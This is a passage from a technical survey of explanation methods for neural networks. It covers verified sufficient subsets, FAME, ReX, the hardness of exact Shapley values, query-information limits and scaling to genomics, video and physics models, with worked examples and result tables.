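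The subset's size depends heavily on ε. On the MNIST network, the average subset had 59 pixels at ε = 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. Anyone who publishes such a subset therefore has to state ε, as they would state the baseline for Shapley values. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) note in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that the minimal sufficient subset is empty if no allowed change to the whole image can alter the prediction. An empty subset doesn't show that the network ignored the image.

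### The deletion algorithm on four features

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient subset requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a range.

1. Fix all the features.
2. Free one feature, in addition to any that are already free.
3. Ask the verifier whether an allowed change to the free features can alter the prediction.
4. If not, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again for good. Then go on to the next feature.

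Suppose an image of a 7 has four features: the bar, the stroke, the smudge and a blank corner. The score for "seven" is 10 points ahead of the runner-up. Changes within ε can reduce this lead by at most 9 points for the bar, 4 for the stroke, 3 for the smudge and 2 for the corner, and the losses from different features are added together. The table shows the algorithm run in two orders.

| Step | Strongest first | Lowest possible lead | Result | Weakest first | Lowest possible lead | Result |
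|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bar | 1 | free | corner | 8 | free |
| 2 | stroke | −3 | fixed | smudge | 5 | free |
| 3 | smudge | −2 | fixed | stroke | 1 | free |
| 4 | corner | −1 | fixed | bar | −8 | fixed |

The first order leaves the stroke, smudge and corner fixed, and the second leaves only the bar fixed. Both subsets are minimal, because freeing any feature in them could make the model predict something other than 7. One pass through the features is enough to ensure this, because a feature that was unsafe to free when many others were fixed is still unsafe to free at the end, when fewer are.

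Only the bar is the smallest possible subset. The deletion algorithm doesn't determine whether the subset it finds is the smallest, and checking takes far more work. To show by direct search that no three pixels of an MNIST digit are sufficient, a program would have to test all 80 million groups of three, which would take about eight months at a quarter of a second per proof. More efficient searches exist, but the next section explains why none is likely to be fast in general.

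Izza and Marques-Silva describe the same structure using contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change could alter the prediction. This example has three such sets, each pairing the bar with one other feature: the stroke, the smudge or the corner. A sufficient subset must include at least one feature from each set, because otherwise every feature in some set could change and alter the prediction. Fixing the bar alone is enough, but if the bar is left free, the stroke, smudge and corner must all be fixed.

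### Which feature to try first

Trying to free the weakest features first usually frees more features overall. Bassan and colleagues compared three orders on MNIST. Starting with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive left an average of 153 pixels in the explanation, compared with 176 for an order based on Shapley values and 231 for going through the image in sequence.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation is supposed to find that out. But a rough guess is enough, because a bad order makes the subset larger but no less sufficient. Sampled scores can therefore safely guide a proof even if they are wrong, although they may not help much. Izza and Marques-Silva tried LIME scores for their contrastive explanations and found them much worse than pixel sensitivity.

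### Why larger images and deeper networks take longer

The deletion algorithm needs one proof per feature, so the number of proofs grows in proportion to n, more slowly than the n² model runs in the earlier sampling illustration. But a single proof can take seconds or hours, while a model run took half a millisecond.

A verifier has to account for every value that each unit in the network might take. It can pass ranges of values from layer to layer, as Verified SHAP does, but in a deep network these ranges may become too loose to prove anything. An exact verifier can instead split a unit into two cases, active and inactive. Each split can double the work, and a deeper network has more units to split. Both problems get worse as the algorithm frees more pixels, so the later proofs are harder.

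To measure the effect of network size, Bassan and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm on three CIFAR-10 networks, each with 1,024 input pixels. It took about 8 minutes on the smallest network, 17 on the medium one and 33 on the largest.

The next table uses their average times on three other tests to estimate the time for larger images. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs. The last two columns assume that the time per pixel stays the same.

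| Network | Pixels | Measured time | At 10,000 pixels | At 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 3.5 minutes | 44 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 31 minutes | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 6.5 hours | 2.7 days | 13 days |

These estimates are optimistic, since larger images leave more pixels free and are usually processed by larger networks. Still, they suggest that 10,000 proofs would be feasible if each continued to need this little computation. The network is therefore likely to be a greater obstacle than the number of pixels.

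Binary search can reduce the number of proofs by freeing or fixing whole blocks of features at once. For contrastive explanations, Izza and Marques-Silva show that it needs on the order of k log n queries, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest explanation, so it helps only if k is small. On one MNIST network, the explanations averaged 186 pixels, and binary search used 1,235 queries, more than the 784 needed to test each pixel in turn.

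Running queries in parallel saves time. With 30 processors, Izza and Marques-Silva's method took about 16 minutes on their largest MNIST network, while ordinary binary search never finished within four hours. On the network with 186-pixel explanations, the method was hardly faster than binary search (588 seconds against 611), although binary search ran out of time on a fifth of the images.

### Proving on a smaller network

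Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each proof by replacing the network with a smaller one. Their method merges units that behave alike and gives a range for each output, instead of a single number, to account for the error from merging. The range always contains the original network's output, so a subset of input features that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original.

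The reverse doesn't hold. In one of their toy examples, the predicted class scores between 17 and 59 on the merged network, and the rival class scores between 4 and 28. The ranges overlap, so the proof fails. After the program splits one unit off again, the ranges narrow to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, and the proof succeeds.

The full procedure starts with 10% of the units. When a proof fails, the program looks for an input that changes the merged network's prediction and runs the original network on it. If the original network's prediction changes too, the feature has to stay fixed. If not, the program restores another 10% of the units and tries again.

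| Images | Deletion on the original network | With merging | Pixels left at the time limit, original | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Either method can safely be stopped early, because the fixed pixels are sufficient at every stage, even though they are not yet minimal. Merging saved between 36% and 56% of the time, which is useful, but a twofold speed-up can at most double the number of pixels one can handle.

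### FAME: freeing many pixels with one proof

Boumazouza and colleagues show why it is unsound to test every feature separately and then free all those that pass, although this would be quicker. In the four-feature example, each feature passes alone, since freeing even the bar reduces the lead by only 9, but freeing all four could reduce it by 18.

FAME adds up the possible losses before it frees anything. For each rival class j, a verifier supplies a linear upper bound on how far the rival's score can rise above the predicted class's. FAME can free a set A of features together if

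$$\max_{j \ne y}\Bigl(b_j + \sum_{i\in A} c_{j,i}\Bigr) \le 0$$

where b_j is the bound at the original image and c_{j,i} is the most that feature i can add to it. In the example, b is −10 and the corner, smudge and stroke add 2, 3 and 4. The total is −1, so FAME frees all three at once. With several rivals, it picks the features that use up the smallest share of any rival's allowance.

The bounds are loose if every pixel may change at once. FAME therefore first assumes that at most m pixels change, frees at most m pixels on that basis, and recomputes the bounds with those pixels free. It repeats these steps with different values of m until it can free no more pixels this way, then tests the remaining pixels one by one.

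On small networks, Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX, which implements the deletion algorithm. For a convolutional MNIST network, VeriX+ left 160 pixels after 57 seconds, and FAME left 122 after 6 seconds. A final exact check reduced FAME's subset to 114 pixels but increased the total time to 34 seconds. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, however, FAME left 333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+.

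The largest test used CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels, a small residual network with five convolutional layers, and ε = 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only five or six pixels because the bounds were loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. For the complete procedure, Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 freed pixels and give no separate running time. The last step can only free more pixels, so the two averages may come from different sets of images, but they don't confirm this.

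Freeing 241 pixels leaves 783 fixed, about three-quarters of the image. The proof that these 783 are sufficient is valid, but a reader learns little from it about which part of the picture mattered. The proof also doesn't establish that the subset is minimal. Many of the 783 pixels may be irrelevant in ways that the bounds are too loose to show.

### Space explanations: one proof for a whole region

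Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, avoid testing features one at a time by asking for a different kind of answer. A space explanation is a formula that describes a region of inputs, all of which the network puts in the same class. For the four-feature 7, such a formula could be

$$9b + 4s + 3m + 2c < 10$$

where each letter measures, from 0 to 1, how far one of the four pieces has moved towards its worst allowed value. By this formula, the bar can move a tenth of the way even if the other three change completely. A sufficient subset can't express that, since it treats each feature as either fixed or free.

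To find the formula, a solver starts from two statements that can't both be true: "the input is this image" and "the network gives a different class". It proves that they contradict each other, then uses Craig interpolation to extract from the proof a weaker version of the first statement that still contradicts the second. This takes one query regardless of the number of features.

Labbaf and colleagues compared space explanations with VeriX on MNIST digits resized from 10 by 10 pixels (100 inputs) to 50 by 50 (2,500 inputs), using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. VeriX's running time rose steeply with image size, while the running time for space explanations stayed fairly stable. When the number of hidden layers increased from one to four, VeriX slowed down moderately and space explanations slowed down much more, probably because their solver has no optimisations for neural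 networks.

The formulas are hard to read. For ordinary MNIST digits and a network with one hidden layer, most variants had 209 conditions, and one had more than 67,000. The formulas took about ten seconds to compute, but attempts to shorten the 209-condition ones reached the two-hour limit for the 50 test images. Labbaf and colleagues say that the two kinds of explanation aren't directly comparable. The single query scales better with image size, but it doesn't produce a short list of pixels.

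### Testing sufficiency on samples

A program can also fix a subset of the features, fill in the others at random and run the network repeatedly. If the prediction never changes in 3,000 independent runs, then with 95% confidence it changes for fewer than 0.1% of such inputs. At 2,000 runs a second, this takes 1.5 seconds, whatever the number of features.

Testing random inputs doesn't guarantee that the prediction holds for every input, and in large images the worst case can be far worse than the typical one. Suppose the predicted class leads by 10, and each of 10,000 free pixels can raise or lower that lead by up to 0.002. If they all change in the worst direction, the lead falls by 20 and the prediction changes. If they change at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by about 0.1. A million random tests would find no counterexample, while an attack that follows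 the gradient would find one at once.

Anchors and SIS search for sufficient subsets without proving that they are sufficient. Bassan and colleagues checked the subsets with a verifier at the small distances given earlier. Anchors' subsets were sufficient for 25% of MNIST digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The figures for SIS were 22%, 6% and 0%. Anchors took about a second or less per image.

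*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) reports much higher rates after testing subsets with an attack instead of a proof. Anchors' subsets withstood the attack for 98% of MNIST digits, 86% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 89% of ImageNet photographs, even though it could change pixels by up to 0.12. The networks were different, which may explain part of the gap. But testing with an attack is also likely to be too lenient, because the attack can miss counterexamples, while requiring a proof is likely to be too strict, because a verifier with loose bounds can fail to prove that a sufficient subset is sufficient.

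### Requiring sufficiency only with high probability

Another option is to change the goal itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur define a subset S as probabilistically sufficient if

$$\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[\,z \text{ gets the same class as } x \,\bigm|\, z_S = x_S\,\bigr] \ge 1-\delta$$

where D is a chosen distribution of inputs and δ is the share of exceptions allowed. Watson and colleagues' measure of sufficiency, from the first section, is a probability of this kind. Random sampling suits this goal well because it estimates exactly the quantity in the definition. The program should use fresh samples for the final check, though, since the winner among thousands of candidate subsets may owe its place to luck.

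Even a correct result allows exceptions, which may include the images that matter most. The result also holds only for D. On MNIST, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that the prediction stayed the same for 91% of digits when the pixels outside Anchors' subset took random values, but for only 16% when those pixels were set to black.

### ReX: a greedy search guided by responsibility

ReX again uses a fixed baseline. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) call a subset of pixels an explanation if the network still gives the original class when every other pixel is set to a predefined masking value, and if no smaller part of the subset is enough. Testing whether a subset is sufficient takes a single model run.

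The search relies on a measure called responsibility. A feature's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or zero if no explanation contains it. For the first classifier of the 7, the only minimal sufficient subset was the bar and the stroke, so each has responsibility ½ and the smudge has 0.

Exact responsibilities are impractical for thousands of pixels, so ReX approximates them:

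1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, and run the network on their combinations.
2. Estimate each rectangle's responsibility, and divide the important ones further. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
3. Stop when the rectangles have fewer than ten pixels, and share each one's responsibility equally among its pixels.
4. Repeat with other random divisions, for example 20, and average the results.
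5. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal the pixels in order of responsibility until the network gives the original class.

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of model runs ReX needs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. By their formula, 20 starting divisions of a 10,000-pixel image would take roughly 3 million runs, or 27 minutes at 2,000 runs a second. This is a worst case, since ReX normally ignores most of the image after the first few divisions.

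The explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average. The last model run confirms that each explanation is sufficient for the chosen masking value, but it may not be sufficient for other values, and it may not be minimal. For example, if the ranking put the smudge between the bar and the stroke, ReX would reveal all three without testing whether the smudge could be removed.

A deletion pass at the end would remove such extra pixels, using one model run per selected pixel. The result could still contain a smaller explanation, because with a fixed masking value, revealing another pixel can make a sufficient set insufficient. The smudge would do this if revealing it pushed the score below the threshold for "seven". The argument that one pass is enough therefore fails here, although it holds for changes within ε.

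### The sizes reached, and what they mean

| Method | Largest input in these tests | Values allowed for the other features | What is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with merging | 1,024 pixels, two convolutional layers | within 0.01 or 0.001 | sufficient, and minimal if the verifier settles every query |
| FAME | 1,024 pixels, five convolutional layers | within 2/255 | sufficient |
| Space explanations | 2,500 pixels, two hidden layers | any in the region | same class throughout the region, but no subset |
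| Anchors, SIS | ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | sampled | nothing beyond the sampled inputs |
| ReX | ImageNet photographs | one masking value | sufficient for that value |

Methods without proofs handle much larger images and networks, though Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that Anchors and SIS may first reduce the number of features. Comparing the sizes of the subsets is also unfair, because ReX's 5% of a photograph and FAME's three-quarters of one meet different requirements.

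ReX looks for pixels that are enough to produce the prediction when the rest of the picture is removed. FAME looks for pixels that, if held fixed, guarantee that barely visible changes to the others can't alter the prediction. A network might recognise a ladybug from its spots alone but change its prediction after a slight shift in the colour of the leaf. ReX would then return the spots, while a proved subset would also need some of the leaf. Someone who wants to know what the network relied on will probably learn more from ReX, but only the proved subset is useful for ruling out the effects of small disturbances in a safety-critical system.

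The two approaches can also be combined. Proving that a given subset is sufficient takes a single query, and a proof for every feature is needed only to show that the subset is minimal. A program could find a candidate subset by sampling, try to break it with an attack, add pixels until the attack fails, and only then call the verifier. For an image of 10,000 pixels, this would take a handful of proofs instead of 10,000, provided that the network is small enough for the verifier to finish a proof at all.

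## Why does full explanation stay out of reach for larger inputs?

Even a verifier that never failed would not make it possible to explain every prediction in full. Computing exact scores can take exponential time. Each model run gives only limited information about the features, however well a program chooses its masks. A complete explanation may also be too long for anyone to read.

### Exact Shapley values are as hard as counting

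The Shapley formula has exponentially many terms, but this alone doesn't prove that Shapley values are hard to compute, because there might be a shortcut, as there is for decision trees and product games. The question is whether any shortcut could work for all neural networks.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that if hidden features take random values independently of each other, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. A fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other.

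The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the average output. Anyone who has all the scores can therefore work out the average by running the model once to get v(N) and subtracting the sum of the scores.

The other direction is more surprising. Suppose a program could instantly compute a model's average output when each feature is visible with probability t. It could then score the bar of the 7 without looking at any single mask:

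1. Hide the bar, and compute the average output for three different values of t.
2. Each average is a weighted sum of three unknowns: the total outputs over masks that show none, one or both of the other pieces. Solve for these totals, which are 1, 2 and 1 for the first classifier.
3. Do the same with the bar visible. The totals are now 3, 10 and 7.
4. Multiply the differences (2, 8 and 6) by the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and add them up. The result is 4, the bar's exact score.

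With 10,000 features, the same procedure would need 10,000 values of t instead of three, which is manageable, but the averages are hard to compute. For example, a network can output 1 if its on-off inputs satisfy a logical formula, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all 2ⁿ inputs, multiplied by 2ⁿ, is the number of ways to satisfy the formula. Counting these is the standard example of a #P-hard problem. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would also solve thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

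Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even for logistic regression, if the output is a probability, and for networks with sigmoid units. Marzouk and colleagues proved that it is also hard for binarised networks with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit can check one condition of a logical formula, and the output unit can check that all the conditions hold, so even a shallow network can encode the counting problem.

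*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of filling in hidden features and finds that exact Shapley scores are hard to compute for neural networks even with the simplest, a fixed baseline. It also finds that, for a collection of decision trees, exact scores are easy to compute if the output is the sum of the trees' values but hard if it is the class that wins the trees' vote.

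### What the hardness theorems leave open

These theorems are about the worst case in a family of ever larger networks. If most computer scientists are right, no algorithm is fast for every network in the family. A particular trained network may still be easy to explain, as the Verified SHAP test on an MNIST digit showed. But the same method found no tight bounds for a tabular dataset with only 28 features, so trained networks aren't always easy to explain.

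In their work on tensor networks, Marzouk and colleagues traced the hardness of binarised networks to width, not depth. The conversion into chains of tables described earlier takes time proportional to

$$R^{W} \times \text{a polynomial in the depth and the number of features}$$

where W is the number of units in the widest layer and R is the largest number of agreeing inputs that any unit needs before it switches on. With R = 10, a network five units wide has a first factor of 100,000. At 50 units the factor is 10⁵⁰, and image networks usually have far wider layers than that. This is the time one particular method takes, so a wide network with some other useful structure could still be easy.

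The theorems also concern exact values, while sampling gives approximate ones. If the model's output stays between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 74,000 random orders are enough to estimate one feature's score to within 0.01 with 95% probability, whether the model has 20 features or a million. But this guarantee becomes less useful as the number of features grows, because the average score shrinks and an error of 0.01 soon exceeds most of the scores.

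### How many sufficient subsets an image can have

A search for a minimal sufficient subset usually returns only one, but there may be many others. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) worked out how many in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, using the same definition of sufficiency as ReX, with a fixed masking colour.

No minimal subset can contain another, because the larger one would then not be minimal. A classical result in combinatorics, Sperner's theorem, limits how many sets can satisfy this condition. For n pixels, the maximum is

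$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

A classifier that answers "green" if at least half of the pixels are green reaches this limit when the whole image is green, because any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient subset. There are six such subsets for four pixels, about 10²⁹ for 100 pixels, and a 3,009-digit number of them for 10,000 pixels.

In this example the list is useless, since one sentence describes the classifier better than all the subsets together. But a second or third subset can reveal a fault that the first does not. In a photograph of a tennis player, ResNet50 recognised the racket from two different parts of it and, with slightly higher confidence, from a piece of the player's shorts.

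Chockler and colleagues' program, MultEx, searches different parts of an image for separate sufficient subsets. On 3,923 ImageNet photographs, it typically found three per image for ResNet50, and more than six for only 1% to 2% of images. But it stopped at ten subsets and didn't allow them to overlap. That second rule would limit it to two subsets for the all-green image, whatever the image's size. The low counts therefore don't show that photographs have few sufficient subsets.

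### How much one model run can reveal

Even with unlimited computation, a program would still have to get enough information out of the model. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) analyse this problem in *The Query Channel* as communication over a noisy channel, where the explanation is the message and each model output is a piece of the signal.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model run can return only eight different values, or 3 bits of information, and that the task is to find the 50 relevant features out of 10,000. There are about 2⁴⁵⁰ possible sets of 50. 140 runs can produce only 8¹⁴⁰ = 2⁴²⁰ different sequences of outputs, so any method can give the right answer for at most one in 2³⁰ of the possible sets, or about one in a billion. With fewer than 150 runs, no method can be reliable, even with unlimited computing power.

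Karakaya and Ercetin prove a version of this for noisy outputs. If the explanation contains more bits than the runs can carry, the probability of recovering it exactly falls towards zero as the problem grows. For an additive model with normally distributed noise, one run carries at most

$$C = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right)$$

bits. The signal variance measures how much the output would differ between the explanations that seemed possible beforehand. Three bits per run would mean a signal variance 63 times that of the noise.

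The number of runs T then has to satisfy one of two conditions, depending on the goal:

$$T > \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{n}{k} \quad\text{or}\quad T > \frac{n}{C}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta}$$

The first formula applies to naming k relevant features, and the second to scoring all n features. In the second, B is the largest score and δ is the required precision. The next table assumes 3 bits per run and a precision of one part in 100. For naming features, it uses the exact number of possible sets, which gives slightly more bits than the first formula.

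| Features (n) | Bits to name 50 relevant features | Model runs | Bits to score every feature | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 450 | 150 | 66,000 | 22,000 |
| 50,176 | 570 | 190 | 330,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 780 | 260 | 6.6 million | 2.2 million |

Identifying the relevant features gets only slightly harder as the input grows. If 50 features are relevant, having 100 times as many features to choose from adds only 6.6 bits to the information needed to identify each one. But the information needed to score every feature grows in proportion to the number of features, since each score is a separate piece of information.

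The sampling methods described earlier need far more runs than these minimums. In the earlier illustration, permutation sampling took 100 million runs to score 10,000 features to within about one part in 1,000 of the largest score. That precision is finer than the minimums above assume, but at 3 bits per run it raises the minimum only to 33,000 runs. The limit on information per run therefore doesn't explain why sampling is slow, and a better method might need thousands of times fewer runs.

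The run counts in the table depend heavily on the assumption that each run carries 3 bits. If the noise is as strong as the signal, a run carries half a bit, and every count becomes six times larger. If the noise has ten times the signal's standard deviation, a run carries 0.007 bits, and scoring 10,000 features to one part in 100 takes at least 9 million runs.

Karakaya and Ercetin also prove that, when few features matter, a method exists that succeeds with close to the minimum number of runs. But it compares every possible set of relevant features. They tested it with two relevant features out of 12, which gives only 66 sets, and it began to succeed at about the predicted number of runs. Two ordinary regressions, similar to those in LIME and KernelSHAP, needed more runs. For 50 relevant features out of 10,000, the method would have to compare about 10¹³⁵ sets.

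### Where the information argument is weak

The biggest difficulty is the noise, because an ordinary trained network gives the same output every time it runs on the same masked image. Karakaya and Ercetin therefore count the gap between the network's output and the best additive surrogate as noise. They treat this gap as normally distributed, which they say gives a lower bound on how much information a run can carry. But proving that something is impossible requires an upper bound. If real outputs carry more information than the formula allows, an explanation that the formula rules out may still be possible.

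There is good reason to think that they sometimes do, because the misfit follows from the network's interactions and so has structure that a program can use. For instance, pairing each mask with its complement cancels the effect of all pairwise interactions on the Shapley values. For an exactly additive network, 10,001 runs are enough, which is fewer than half the 22,000 in the table. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because without noise each run carries much more than 3 bits.

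In one experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin replaced the noise with pairwise interactions. Both regressions kept making errors once the interactions became strong. But neither regression had terms for interactions, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that include them.

The theorem has two other conditions. It covers only exact recovery of the explanation, so a method that finds 49 of the 50 relevant features counts as a failure, even though most users would be happy with that result. And if a program chooses its masks based on earlier outputs, the limit of C bits must hold for every run, including runs aimed at the most informative part of the image, not just on average over randomly chosen masks.

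### The test on a photograph

Karakaya and Ercetin illustrate the effect of image resolution with a photograph of an astronaut. Their "model" adds random noise to the total brightness of the visible pixels in a rectangle around the face, so the correct explanation is the face.

With 800 runs, the map highlighted the face when the features were about 60 superpixels, but not when they were about 10,000 separate pixels. This fits the calculation above. At 3 bits per run, 800 runs provide 2,400 bits. Scoring 60 superpixels to one part in 100 takes about 400 bits, while scoring 10,000 pixels takes 66,000.

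They then fixed the number of runs at 300 and increased the number of superpixels. The map agreed well with the correct one when there were well under 150 superpixels, but the agreement collapsed as the number approached 300. A regression starts to have more unknown scores than equations at about that point, so the regression alone could explain the collapse.

A different method might have found the face among 10,000 pixels easily. A 100 by 100 image contains about 25 million rectangles, and identifying one takes only 25 bits, or nine runs at 3 bits each. The task is so large because the pixels are treated as unrelated. Superpixels help because they build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

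The experiment illustrates well why high resolution takes so much computation, but it is weak evidence about real networks because it used a synthetic, additive model with artificial noise and did not test a convolutional network.

### Why a short explanation leaves something out

Even with unlimited computing and information, someone still has to read the explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the function. If the explanation is simpler than the model by this measure, the two must disagree on some input. If they always agreed, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program length.

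We can't tell from this how large the disagreement is or whether it matters. Counting the possible rules gives a better sense of scale. A yes-or-no rule for 20 on-off features can give a separate answer for each of 1,048,576 masks, so most rules take about a million bits to write down. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, so hardly any of these rules fit on one. But networks learn from data with regularities, so they are unlikely to resemble a rule picked at random.

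Rao also shows that explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate. This happens because the function can behave a little differently in each cell of a grid over its inputs. If each feature's range is divided into ten steps, three features give 1,000 cells and 784 pixels give 10⁷⁸⁴.

A full description of an actual network takes far less space than the exponential figure of 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, which fit in a file of roughly 100 megabytes. That file and a short program to run it reproduce the network's output on every possible image. But the file is still too large to help a person understand the network.

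Explaining one prediction is a smaller task than imitating the model everywhere, and Rao shows that such local explanations can be much simpler. Shapley values only divide one difference in output among the features and aren't meant to reproduce the network. Rao's theorem therefore limits surrogates and complete lists of interactions, but not lists of scores.

### How far a local explanation holds

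A local surrogate may match the model only within a limited range of inputs. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes this range with a box that gives an allowed interval for each feature. Inside the box, the surrogate must be close to the model for at least a set share of inputs, such as 99%.

Checking a given box is quick, as with sampled tests of sufficiency: about 460 random inputs that all pass give 99% confidence, whatever the number of features. Finding the largest such box is the hard part. Havasi and colleagues construct a collection of cases that look the same at nearly every input but have different largest boxes. Each model run can rule out only one of them, so in the worst case the search takes on the order of

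$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

runs, the same expression as for sufficient subsets. They call the search infeasible even for 10 to 30 features. By this count alone, that's too gloomy for the lower end of the range: ten features give only 252 runs. Thirty give 155 million, or 22 hours at 2,000 runs a second, and 50 would take about 2,000 years.

Their own algorithm looks for a large box rather than the largest one. It finds an interval for each feature separately, then merges the features into larger groups, shrinking the intervals where necessary. With many features, even a wide box covers little of the input space. A box that spans 90% of the range of each of 50 features contains only 0.5% of all possible inputs.

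### A way out through fewer dimensions

All these exponential figures assume that the features can vary independently, but in real photographs they don't. A set of portraits might differ mainly in the person, the pose, the lighting and a few other things, even if each portrait has 50,176 pixels. If ten quantities were enough to describe the images, dividing each quantity into ten steps would give 10¹⁰ cells, which is still a lot, but far fewer than 10⁵⁰¹⁷⁶. The number of quantities needed to describe the data is its intrinsic dimension. Rao likewise recommends reducing the number of dimensions before trying to explain a model.

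This only helps with ordinary images. Explanations based on masks use half-grey images, which don't look like portraits, so even light masking soon produces images outside the small realistic set. A proof of sufficiency also has to cover tiny changes to individual pixels that no camera would produce. Even for ordinary images, someone has to find the ten quantities and interpret them, because a score is useful if it belongs to something recognizable like "lighting" but explains very little if it belongs to an unnamed mixture of 50,000 pixel values.

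The other way to reduce the size is to show less, since nobody can use a list of 100,000 scores. A heatmap displays them all at once, but the viewer sees shapes rather than individual scores and would hardly notice if most of the small scores were wrong. Heatmaps don't help with tables of 100,000 columns, because neighbouring columns may be unrelated.

### Genetic data

Researchers with very large inputs usually don't attempt a full explanation. In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues used simulated genetic data where they knew which features affected the outcome. One version had 26,000 measurements of gene activity, and the other had 350,000 SNPs, which are positions where people's DNA differs by a single letter.

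All the methods ran on the gene activity data. For the simulated SNPs, the researchers dropped LIME, occlusion and feature ablation as computationally infeasible, and ran another method, GRACES, only up to a limited number of features. Occlusion and ablation both hide parts of the input. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ran on the full data. They work backwards through the network to score all features together, so they don't need a separate run for every SNP.

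Hiding one SNP at a time takes 350,001 runs per person, or about three minutes at 2,000 runs a second. At that rate, the 5,000 people in the larger simulations would take about ten days. The limit isn't absolute, however. The benchmark's memory-use table includes LIME, occlusion and ablation for real SNP data from cancer patients, so "infeasible" may refer to the many repetitions in the simulations.

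Meng and colleagues reported recall, the share of the truly relevant features that appeared near the top of the ranking, rather than accurate scores for all 350,000 features. Their main cut-off was the top 2%, which is 7,000 SNPs. Picking SNPs at random would find 2% of the relevant ones. On real data, where nobody knows which features are truly relevant, they kept 100 features and measured how well these predicted the outcome. Both measures suit a geneticist who wants a shortlist for further study, but they don't show why a network made a particular prediction for a particular person.

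### Video

A video of 180 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, has 9 million pixels. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word of the question and answers as a single feature, rather than scoring every pixel separately. The number of frames ranged from 10 to 180, depending on the model. To hide a frame, they set all its pixels to zero.

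The researchers used 5,000 masks per question, and only 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets, because the full datasets would have taken too long. Their main result is the share of the total score that came from the video, the question and the answers, rather than a list of individual scores. They calculated these shares by adding up the absolute scores of all frames, all words in the question and all words in the answers. For VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, a set of videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, the shares were 30% for the video, 14% for the question and 56% for the answers.

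Adding absolute values stops random errors in the scores from cancelling, so a group with many small scores can look more important than it is. This could inflate the share of the video, which has up to 180 frames. A simpler test in the same paper avoids the problem by hiding each group completely. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema was 70% with everything visible, 64% without the question, 44% without the video and 22% without the answers, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Eight model runs per question would be enough to compute exact Shapley values for the three groups.

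### Physical fields on fine grids

*OperatorSHAP* covers networks that predict physical quantities, such as the speed of a fluid, at every point of a grid. The same network can work on coarse and fine grids, so researchers can observe how the methods fail as the number of features grows.

The next table shows this for the Burgers equation, a simple model of one-dimensional fluid flow. It gives the correlation between each method's scores and reference values, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale. KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR had 2n model runs, with a minimum of 1,024.

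| Grid points | Runs per point | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.958 | 0.900 |

KernelSHAP goes from nearly perfect to useless partly because it had fewer runs per point on the finer grids. If it also drew its masks in complementary pairs, as is common, 2,048 runs would make 1,024 pairs for 1,023 unknown scores, leaving almost no extra pairs to average out the errors. More runs would help, and the reference values came from RegressionMSR with 300,000 runs.

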